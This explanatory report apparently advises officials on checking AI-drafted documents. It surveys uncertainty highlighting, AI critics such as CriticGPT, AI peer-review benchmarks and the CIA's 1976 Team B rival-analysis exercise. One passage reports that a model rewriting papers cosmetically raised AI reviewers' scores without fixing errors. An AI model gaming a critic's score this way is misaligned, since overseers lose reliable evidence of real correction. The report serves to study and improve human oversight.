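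Having a second summary written independently takes less work than commissioning a rival draft, and differences between the two summaries show where to check. But summaries can differ for harmless reasons. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade how important the same details were, the models agreed barely more than chance would predict. Agreement rose substantially when the models worked from written criteria, so both summarisers should know what the signer has to decide. Liu and colleagues found that models from different companies write in similar ways, so two AI summaries may also leave out similar things. A person who has read the source is a better choice to write the second summary, at least when the decision justifies several hours of their time.

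A spot check is the quickest remedy, but the reviewer must start from the source to catch omissions, because checking the summary's claims doesn't show what it left out. Picking source pages at random works badly. If the crucial caveat is on only one of 200 pages, reading ten random pages gives a 5% chance of finding it. The reviewer should first check the places where authors put bad news, such as the limitations section, any dissenting opinion and the notes under the main table.

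Listing the important facts before opening the summary, and then looking for each one, probably also helps. This was the only change that substantially improved Fox and colleagues' AI reviewers. A version that followed this procedure within a single prompt flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. It still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. Unlike those reviewers, an official doing this by hand can ask the signer what would change the decision and put that at the top of the list.

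## Highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI draft

Software can keep a draft at full length and shade the passages most likely to be wrong. A reviewer with time to check one claim in five can then start with the shaded ones. This is different from labeling the sentences that AI wrote. The shading's value depends on how many errors fall outside it and whether people still read the unshaded text.

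### How software decides what to shade

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. The simplest tools shade tokens that had a low probability or many alternatives that were almost as likely. This method can flag correct words as well as errors. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. The year should be 1903, but "physicist" also gets a fairly high uncertainty score because the sentence could have continued in many other ways. Rare names and exact dates have low probabilities even when they are right.

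Repeated sampling compares the meaning of answers instead of single words. The model answers the same question ten or twenty times, and the software identifies claims that change between answers. If some answers give 1901 and others 1903, the year is doubtful. This takes ten to twenty times as much computing, and it can't detect a false claim that the model repeats every time.

Researchers can also look for signs of error inside the model. As the model writes, it passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and a small program called a probe can learn which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany errors. A probe is fast and may detect errors that the wording doesn't reveal. But it needs access to the model's internals, which an office using a commercial chatbot doesn't normally have.

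All these methods compare the model only with itself. Checking a draft against sources can expose a false claim that the model would repeat in every answer. The tool in *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025), for example, splits a text into claims and shows evidence from the web for each one. It can use only what a search finds, so it would struggle to check a ministry's unpublished figures. It can also make mistakes because it relies on language models for several steps.

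Asking the model whether its claims are true is much less useful, at least with the small model that Zhang and colleagues tested. That model answered "True" for 93.8% of its claims. No method can highlight a fact that the draft leaves out.

### How many errors SpanUQ leaves unmarked

SpanUQ combines repeated sampling with a probe. Zhang and colleagues gave 20,000 prompts, mostly factual questions, to Qwen3-14B, a small open model. For each prompt the model wrote one main answer and 20 more with some randomness. A second model split the main answer into short claims, called spans, and judged whether each of the 20 other answers supported a span, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The span's uncertainty score is

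contradictions / (contradictions + supports)

so a span that 12 answers support, four contradict and four ignore scores 4/16, or 0.25. The researchers then trained the probe to predict this score from the model's internal state. The probe adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to write.

Because the score measures agreement, not truth, five people outside the project checked 2,000 randomly chosen spans and had to cite an outside source for every verdict. Of the 291 spans that scored 0.5 or more, 77.7% were wrong. The last column below can be calculated from the two before it.

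| Uncertainty score | Spans | Share wrong | Wrong spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 0.8 and above | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

That makes 373 errors in all. The 291 high-scoring spans contain about 226 of them, so a reader who checked only those spans would miss 147 errors, or 39%. If the threshold were lowered to 0.2, the reader would check 438 spans and miss 91 errors, or 24%. Lowering it further would help much less, because those 91 errors are scattered among 1,562 spans on which the 20 answers almost always agreed. Zhang and colleagues call false claims that recur across answers "confident hallucinations".

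These figures describe the slow method, which needs 20 extra answers. The probe needs less computation but is less accurate. The researchers report how many errors remain in the unshaded spans when the probe shades the most uncertain 20%, 40% or 60%, so readers can calculate what they would miss by reading only the shaded text.

| Share of spans shaded | Errors missed | Share of the newly shaded spans that are wrong |
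|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 51% |
| 40% | 25% | 18% |
| 60% | 14% | 11% |

Token probabilities did worse, missing 65% of the errors when a fifth of the spans were shaded. An office can't simply shade more, because about half of the first marks point to a real error but only 18% of the next batch do (last column), which is no better than picking spans at random from the whole text.

Nearly one span in five was wrong in this test. A leading model would make far fewer mistakes, but the test can't show how many of them a probe would find. If better models mostly stop making the errors on which their answers vary, the probe could miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

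### Whether people find more errors

Early experiments with highlighting were encouraging. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that 30 programmers working with AI-written code finished faster when the software highlighted the code they were most likely to need to edit. Highlighting tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability didn't help. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues found that people using AI search spotted wrong information much more often when colours marked the doubtful parts.

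Much of the research since then has measured opinions. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) tested how uncertainty highlighting, references, explanations and social feedback each affected trust. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people trusted a model more when they saw factuality scores, in any of six formats, than when they saw none. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, found that people preferred a design that coloured every phrase by its score and thought it made an answer's accuracy easier to check, though this doesn't show that they would find more errors.

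In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) had 148 employees of their company read short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
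|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful text highlighted | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable text highlighted | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful text removed | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful text made vague | 90% | 56% |

Accuracy differed clearly only between highlighting the doubtful text and removing it or making it vague. The low score for highlighting is puzzling, because human fact-checkers made the marks, and anyone who followed the marks should have got nearly every answer right. Some participants may not have understood the orange shading, or the result may be partly due to chance, because each group had only about 30 people. The drop in Wikipedia visits was also within the range of chance, though it would be worrying if it were real.

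Do and Geyer conclude that hiding doubtful content can work better than highlighting it. That may suit someone who wants a quick biography, but it is a poor way to prepare a draft for signature. Removing a doubtful sentence turns a visible error into an omission, which is harder for a reviewer to find. Their vague version changes "Paris in 1950" to "another country in the 1950s", and a regulation with a deadline that loose would be useless. Real tools would also hide correct text, since 22% of the high-scoring spans in the SpanUQ check were correct.

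A more elaborate tool, *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), helped people choose what to check. It marks doubtful words, sentences and connections between statements, and ranks them in a side panel. Clicking a mark opens a note on what might be wrong and how to check it. Eighteen people each reviewed two AI-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate, with only five checks allowed per text. They had U-Lens for one text and, for the other, a label on each sentence showing low, medium or high support.

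With U-Lens, participants used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged 72.5% of the checked passages correctly, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but that difference could be chance. Nearly all of their checks with U-Lens were on passages with real errors, so they misjudged about a quarter of those errors even after the tool had directed them to the right passages.

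Everyone in the study worked with marks, so it can't show whether U-Lens beats careful reading. The researchers also excluded texts that were nearly flawless, and in a better draft more of the checks would be wasted. The study does suggest that a short ranked list is more useful than a label on every sentence. Participants said the labels often marked so many sentences that they still had to work out where to start. In the study by Do and colleagues, people liked seeing every phrase coloured, but a reviewer who can make only five checks needs to know which five matter most.

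### What happens to the unmarked text

Thirteen of the 18 participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details, such as a birthplace, that they would normally have assumed were right. Several also said they paid less attention to text it had not marked. One said there was "no way" they would verify an unmarked sentence, and another admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Another participant instead spent extra time looking for problems that the tool might have missed.

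Readers may also assume that somebody has checked the unmarked passages. One chatbot user interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) assumed that a high-confidence label meant the AI had already verified its answer. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 Americans, most participants saw a chatbot's answer labelled as high or low confidence, regardless of whether it was correct. They rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and of low-confidence ones at 3.62. Whether the answer was actually correct made almost exactly the same difference to their ratings. The effect was small, and these labels covered whole answers, but readers could similarly take unshaded text as a sign of high confidence.

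Highlighting supporting facts can also mislead readers. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlights which facts in the question its answer relies on. The highlights helped people recognise correct answers but tended to make them accept wrong ones too. Another model, asked to rate the highlights, gave high confidence to 73% of those in wrong answers and 79% of those in correct ones.

Two studies offer some evidence against neglect. Do and Geyer found no clear drop in the use of sources, and in Spatharioti's experiment the highlighting improved decisions but otherwise changed little about how people searched. Neither study compared how many errors people missed in unmarked text with and without marks nearby. The circuit-board experiment described earlier came closer to that comparison. People who followed the robot's marks found 21% fewer of the defects the robot had missed than people working alone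 did.

Suppose a reviewer finds 50% of the errors in an unmarked draft, but 80% of the errors in shaded passages when parts of the draft are shaded. If attention to the unshaded text falls in the same proportion as it did with the circuit boards, the reviewer finds 39% of the errors there. The table compares this reviewer with one who skips the unshaded text, for each of the two detection methods from the SpanUQ test, with a fifth of the text shaded.

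| Method | Errors in shaded text | Found by someone who reads everything | Found by someone who reads only the shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ's probe | 55% | 62% | 44% |
| Token probabilities | 35% | 54% | 28% |

Either tool would help the first reviewer, though the weaker one only slightly, but both would leave the second reviewer worse off than with no tool. A busy signer is more likely to read like the second reviewer, so somebody else should use the marks before the draft reaches the signer.

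### What a signer should ask about the tool

A supplier may advertise how often the tool's marks are right, which was 77.7% for SpanUQ. The signer should ask what share of errors the tool leaves unmarked, and in what kind of document. SpanUQ's prompts included trivia, biographies and questions typed into Google, so its results are a poor guide to how a probe would perform on a regulation. An office can measure the miss rate by running the tool on twenty AI drafts that staff have already checked in full. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model that writes the drafts, because SpanUQ needs a newly trained probe for each model.

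Zhang and colleagues advise against any display that implies somebody has verified the unflagged text, which would rule out shading it green. An office could also have reviewers note their own doubts on a clean copy before they switch the marks on. This requires a second pass, and its benefit is untested, but reviewers would read the unflagged text at least once without the tool's influence.

Someone should check a random sample of the unmarked claims in each important draft, even if the tool has been reliable in the past. Suppose a report makes 300 claims and the tool marks 60 as uncertain. A reviewer checks all 60 and finds 31 errors, then checks a random 30 of the other 240 and finds three. At that rate, the unmarked text contains about 24 errors, so the tool has missed roughly 24 of 55 errors, or 44%, and the report should go back for a full check. At five minutes a claim, the 90 checks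 take seven and a half hours, compared with 25 hours for all 300. Finding no errors in the sample would be reassuring, but the rest of the unmarked text could still contain some.

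## AI critics that help people find errors

Shading shows a reviewer where an error may be, but not what is wrong. An AI critic is a model that lists suspected errors in a text, usually with a reason for each, and leaves a person to judge them. It can also point out omissions, which shading can't. Much of the research on critics goes back to experiments that OpenAI published in 2022. Later researchers have mostly measured how many planted errors the models find by themselves, rather than how many a person finds with their help.

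### OpenAI's experiments with summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a short text and to criticise such summaries, using criticisms written by people as examples. One text was a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. Its last words reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that it should have mentioned the video game, an omission that nobody could spot from the summary alone.

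In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people looked for flaws in summaries, either with eight of the model's criticisms or without help. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. Some of the summaries each contained an important but subtle flaw that a human writer had planted to mislead readers. People found that flaw 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without them.

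For every ten flaws an unaided reader found, a reader given the model's list of flaws reported about 15, roughly ten taken straight from the list and five of their own. Readers with the list may have added so few because it already covered flaws they would have found, or because they looked less hard. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could often detect a flawed summary without producing a criticism that named the flaw. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models, so a short list of criticisms is weak evidence that a draft is sound. The task was also easy, since a person can judge one of these summaries in only about ten minutes.

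### CriticGPT and the bugs it invented

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to critique computer code. They trained it mainly on bugs that people had inserted on purpose. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as a reviewer would. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractor also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. The known bug gave the contractors something definite to look for. They agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such critiques did much worse.

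The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They helped mainly by deleting bad comments. The joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews people wrote alone.

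A longer list of criticisms is more likely to include real bugs, but also imaginary ones. OpenAI's software made this trade-off adjustable. It generated 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code, scored them for quality and added a bonus for every passage a critique commented on. A larger bonus produced longer lists, with more real bugs and more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best for their purpose of training better models. For an office, the best setting depends on how many criticisms somebody has time to check.

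CriticGPT also reviewed answers, most of them not code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference probably comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had objected to. Picking out suspicious answers is useful in itself, but the second raters did not find about three in four of those objections serious.

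### How many errors newer models find

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial review service, caught 30. Litvak notes that a similar test across eight fields, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), had a best result of about 72%.

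How many errors an AI critic finds depends heavily on the model. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee's report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found about 60% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. A 978-line set of instructions raised Claude to 53% and Gemini to 37% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's result. Newer versions of all three models have since come out, so the ranking is out of date, but an office that picks a critic without testing it could still end up with one that misses most errors.

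The table compares GPT-5.5, given the long instructions, with Skepthical, a system built by the same researchers. Skepthical downloads the cited papers and runs code to check calculations.

| Kind of planted error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported source | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Wrong number | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
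| Wrong mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| Other, such as a contradiction | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |

Letting AI critics open the sources helped a great deal in astrophysics but not in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature in training. Most models have not been trained on a ministry's internal studies and consultation responses, so an AI critic checking government drafts probably needs the sources, as in astrophysics.

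Even with a source to cite, models can accept errors too readily. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations. They caught nearly every citation to the wrong case. When the citation named the right case but the wrong page, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest errors in court opinions. They often missed these errors because the wrong page dealt with the same topic.

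Critics are better at noticing when a document contradicts itself. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. In one case, an AI was the only reviewer to question a contradiction about a device's protective coating. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), Teo, Yamada and colleagues measured this ability by inserting 1,164 contradictions, each into a separate copy of an AI research paper. Their system reviewed each copy four times. For over 70% of the contradictions about a paper's main claims, at least one of the four reviews caught the problem. The system caught fewer of the contradictions about details.

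The same system did far worse on real errors that had led authors to withdraw their papers. It identified the stated error in 16% of cases, or 26% counting similar complaints. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, and most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, which it was not designed to review. Still, the drop is large enough that an office should not expect a critic that found 70% of planted errors to find 70% of the errors in the office's own drafts.

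AI critics are still weakest at catching omissions. Together, Litvak's systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, for example, he had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be unreported.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 conference papers. Two models found 12.1% of them when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check the paper's claims against its tables and figures. Neither model found any of the statements that reversed the direction of a trend. These were older models whose weights anyone can download, and the best results above are much higher. Explicit instructions may still help newer models. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a newer Claude model looked up more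 figures in AI-drafted financial briefs when its instructions truthfully gave a higher error rate, so an office that has measured its own error rate could include that rate in the critic's instructions.

Alharbi also tested whether author and institution names affect the reviews. The models saw papers with no authors named, with authors from leading universities, or with authors from invented, modest-sounding institutions. The names made no significant difference to the scores or to the share of errors found. Earlier studies that Alharbi cites found that AI reviewers favoured prestigious institutions, so the result may not hold for every model. Removing these names from a draft before the critic sees it takes a few seconds and eliminates this possible source of bias.

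Human reviewers also miss many errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. An AI critic that finds half of the errors could therefore do much better than an unaided reader, provided someone acts on what it finds.

### AI help in real reviews

Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with over 24,000 submissions. Of the papers whose authors accepted either policy on AI use, the organisers assigned a random 10% to reviewers who were not allowed to use language models. Reviewers of the rest could include some who were allowed to use a model to understand the paper and polish their reviews. The conference accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, and the average scores were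 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer where the organisers allowed AI.

The experiment tested policies, and neither policy allowed reviewers to ask a model for a paper's weaknesses. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those with limited permission reported a forbidden use. Nobody measured whether the reviews were accurate. The experiment suggests that letting people use AI for reading and polishing changes their verdicts very little. Among reviewers who used a model, 84% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, but the pilots in the flight simulator misremembered their own checks, which is a reason not to rely on such answers.

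A different conference, ICLR 2025, gave reviewers AI feedback on the reviews they had submitted. The tool looked for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional language. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. About 78% had considered revising their review, and 57% said they did so. Most of the edits they described added explanations or clarified wording, and one reviewer had changed some language but no decisions. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The survey found no evidence that people felt less accountable for their reviews, but it relied on the opinions and recollections of a small group of volunteers and did not measure how many errors the feedback helped catch.

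The study closest to an office's daily routine is of Copilot Reviewer, a tool on the code-sharing website GitHub that comments on proposed changes before a human maintainer decides whether to accept them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers who began using the tool with 1,902 who did not. Adopters went on to review about 10% more proposals, with 14% more comments on each. Proposals from people went through slightly faster with the tool, but those from automated accounts went through more slowly.

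Xu and colleagues measured workload and speed, so their results don't show whether the tool caught more bugs. The maintainers also chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been expecting more work. But the tool could plausibly have led to the extra proposals, because contributors who can count on instant feedback have less reason to hold back unfinished work. A ministry whose critic comments on every draft within a minute could also receive more drafts, and its reviewers could end up spending the time they save on each draft reading the additional ones.

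### Shared blind spots, false criticisms and lazy reading

A critic from the same model family as the drafter may accept the drafter's mistakes, so a critic from another developer should find more. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each, the repeats caught nothing new, while pooling different models raised the total from 71 errors to 91. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models, and only about a third of the errors caught by at least one of them were caught by all three. Self-criticism can still help, as it did in OpenAI's 2022 experiments, where the critic was the same model that wrote many of the summaries.

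Using a critic from a second developer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking together found 93 of 100 errors, but they should have found all 100 if their misses had been independent.

False criticisms waste the signer's limited time, but the rates in formal tests are encouraging. Most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested had false-positive rates below 10% on papers without planted errors, though this counted only clear-cut criticisms. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes that an AI checker reported in published AI papers. But half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote without access to a paper's figures described the figures anyway.

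The bigger problem may be criticisms that are correct but unimportant. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 on each. At five minutes a comment, checking one paper's list would take more than four hours. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at another conference, AAAI-26, in which respondents rated AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to make technical errors of their own.

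An office can deal with much of this by requiring every criticism to quote the sentence it objects to and the source that contradicts it. Software can then discard any criticism whose quotations don't appear in the documents, and a person can judge most of the others by comparing two passages. A criticism with accurate quotations can still be wrong. In the legal citation test, prompts that tied the models more closely to the text of the page led them to catch more errors but also to raise more false alarms.

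The criticism must also identify the actual error. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the mistakes in long answers about medicine, law, science and code, so that researchers can tell when a critic rejects a flawed answer for the wrong reason. In an office, a criticism that misidentifies the error could lead an aide to change a correct figure and leave the wrong one next to it.

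People may also read less carefully, like the students who followed a robot's marks on circuit boards. OpenAI's readers added few flaws to the model's list, and contractors using CriticGPT kept or deleted its comments more often than they wrote new ones. One remedy, as with highlighting, is to have reviewers note their own doubts first. ICLR did something similar by sending its feedback only after reviewers had submitted their reviews, but its experienced reviewers were reluctant to revise. People who note their doubts first may then dismiss good advice, like the radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first. Nobody has tested whether people catch more errors when they see an AI critic's list before or after their own reading. An office could find out by planting errors in twenty drafts and trying each order on half of them.

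When a drafting model revises its work until an AI critic approves it, with no person involved, the critic's score can rise even if the model corrects no errors. Baumann and colleagues gave a model research papers together with AI reviews of them, and asked it to rewrite the papers. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, although the changes were only cosmetic. An office should therefore ignore a critic's overall score and have a person confirm that each important criticism led to a real correction.

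### Twelve criticisms and 30 minutes

Suppose an official has 30 minutes to decide whether a 90-page AI-drafted plan for a flood barrier can go to the minister. An AI critic from another developer has made 12 criticisms, each quoting the plan and any source it relies on. Reading the plan at two minutes a page would take three hours, and checking all 12 criticisms at about five minutes each would take an hour. These numbers are illustrative.

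She spends the first five minutes reading the plan's two-page summary and writing down three things the plan must cover: the cost, the legal power to buy the land, and the effect on villages downstream. She then opens the list of criticisms, reads it in four minutes, and marks the five that would change the decision if they were true. The other seven concern dates, wording and missing references, and she sends them to the aide who produced the draft, who must answer each one by quoting the relevant passage. Checking the five takes her 20 minutes.

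| Criticism | What she opens | Minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary puts the cost at £42 million, but a table on page 61 says £54 million | Both pages | 2 | Correct |
| The Act cited does not allow the council to buy the land | The Act | 5 | Wrong, because a later subsection allows it |
| The flood risk comes from a study of another river | The study's abstract | 4 | Correct |
| The plan claims wide public support without saying that only 48 people replied | The consultation chapter | 3 | Wrong, because page 70 gives the number |
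| Maintenance costs stop after ten years, though the barrier should last 50 | The cost annex | 6 | Correct |

None of the 12 criticisms mentions the villages downstream. In her last minute she searches the plan for their names and finds none of them, so it has a serious omission that the critic missed.

If she had checked the list in page order, she would have reached about six of the 12 criticisms and might have spent half of her time on dates and references. By sorting first, she confirmed three serious errors, and she can use that number to estimate roughly how many are left. If the critic finds 60% of such errors, the plan probably contained about five, and two remain. If the critic finds only 25%, close to the rate on the withdrawn papers, the plan contained about 12, and nine remain. Either way, the plan needs a full check before it goes to the minister.

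## Rival drafts and devil's advocates: the CIA's 1976 Team B exercise

An AI critic responds to an existing draft, so it may accept the draft's framing and overlook questions the draft leaves out. An institution can instead have a second author answer the same question from the same material, then compare the two texts. US intelligence tried this in 1976 with its estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. People still disagree about the result, largely because of how officials chose the second group of authors.

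### Why outsiders got the same intelligence

Each year the US intelligence agencies wrote a secret National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, which could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed these estimates understated the Soviet build-up. Its chairman asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would study the agencies' own data. William Colby, then the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed. This account comes from *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's review of the exercise.

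Bush's office and the board set up three outside teams. Two studied technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third, led by the Harvard professor Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by Team B. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA has since declassified, states that its members were "deliberately selected" because they took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to find out whether the data supported a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested.

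At their first meeting, on 18 August, the members of Team B agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes (CIA, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives*, 1976). They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, although their library of documents was not due to be complete for another five days. They were experienced analysts and had probably already formed a view of earlier estimates, but this was early to settle on a conclusion. They had 12 weeks in all, which they admitted in their report was too little.

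### Where the two readings differed

Team B mainly criticized the agencies for assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a habit it called "mirror-imaging". Since Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, the agencies treated Soviet weapons mainly as a deterrent in their estimates. Team B relied more on Soviet military doctrine and concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

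| Question | Official estimates | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| What is the new Backfire bomber for? | Mainly targets in Europe and China | Possibly targets in the United States too, with perhaps 500 aircraft built by early 1984 |
| Can the Soviets find US missile submarines in the open ocean? | Little prospect within ten years | Nobody can say, and they may already have deployed some systems that do |

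The evidence on the Backfire was mixed. Every Backfire that US intelligence had seen was equipped for refuelling in the air, which would let it fly much further. But the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, and their crews had rarely been seen practising refuelling. Team B reported all of this. A president who read both texts would have learned that the dispute depended less on the aircraft's range than on tankers and training, and could have asked for more intelligence on those. Showing readers what a dispute depends on is the best use of a rival draft, because a single draft can present an uncertain judgment as a confident one without the reader noticing.

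Team B's argument about submarines was much weaker. The Soviets had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, yet no such system had appeared. Team B found this hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one unseen. By that reasoning, even failing to find a system would count as evidence that it existed. But the team also noted that the agencies admitted large gaps in their information on Soviet research, which is a fair objection to a firm ten-year forecast.

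### Judging a team that was chosen for its views

The Senate committee reviewed the procedure and chose not to judge who was right about the Soviet Union. It found that the technical teams were the most useful, because they and the agencies' analysts had learned from each other. Team B and the analysts had learned little from each other. The committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome, and that Team B had spent much of its effort criticising old estimates when it should have written an alternative to the new one. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders.

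Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose people who doubted the estimates, since the purpose was to find out why the estimates had gone wrong. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He pointed out that in earlier estimates, analysts had predicted that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that they were unlikely to exceed it substantially, but the Soviets did both.

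Wallop was right that accuracy matters, but Team B has not done well on that measure either. According to Anne Hessing Cahn's 1993 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Soviet Union had 235 Backfires in 1984, less than half the number Team B had thought possible. The scholar Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, concluded that "virtually all" of the team's criticisms proved to be wrong. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) nevertheless finds that Team B's conclusions influenced later US estimates of Soviet intentions. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the team's method, arguing that American analysts continue to make some of the mistakes the team identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation.

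A predictable dissent carries little information. Suppose a president thinks there is a 50% chance that Soviet leaders believe they could win a nuclear war. Suppose also that a team chosen for its gloomy views has a 95% chance of reporting that they believe this if they do, and a 90% chance if they don't. Its report should raise the president's estimate only to 51%. If a team with mixed views has an 80% chance of reporting this when it is true and a 30% chance when it is false, the same report should raise the estimate to 73%.

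The team's arguments are more useful than its verdict, because a reader can check whether a bomber has a refuelling probe no matter who points it out. Moynihan's defence of the selection therefore works only if the reader treats the rival text as a list of points to check, not as a second opinion. The committee wanted future panels to be broadly representative. That would make their verdicts more useful, but a broad panel may also be more tempted to compromise on a bland text.

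### Rival drafts, red teams and devil's advocates compared

Team B was supposed to write an independent assessment, but it behaved more like a red team, a separate group assigned to look for weaknesses in a plan or text. A devil's advocate has a third role, which is to argue against a proposal regardless of their own beliefs.

Suppose an AI-drafted report advises a city to merge two fire stations. A rival drafter receives the emergency-call records and the question, but not the report, and might recommend keeping both stations and selling a depot. A red team receives the report and looks for flaws in it. It might find that the draft used driving times measured at night, when the roads are empty. A devil's advocate argues for keeping both stations even if the case for merging them is overwhelming. The rival drafter is the most likely to find an option missing from the report, but has to do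 all the work again. The red team can spend the same hours on the weakest parts of the argument. The devil's advocate is useful mainly when everybody has agreed too quickly, and because their role is to object, the signer learns nothing from the mere fact that they do.

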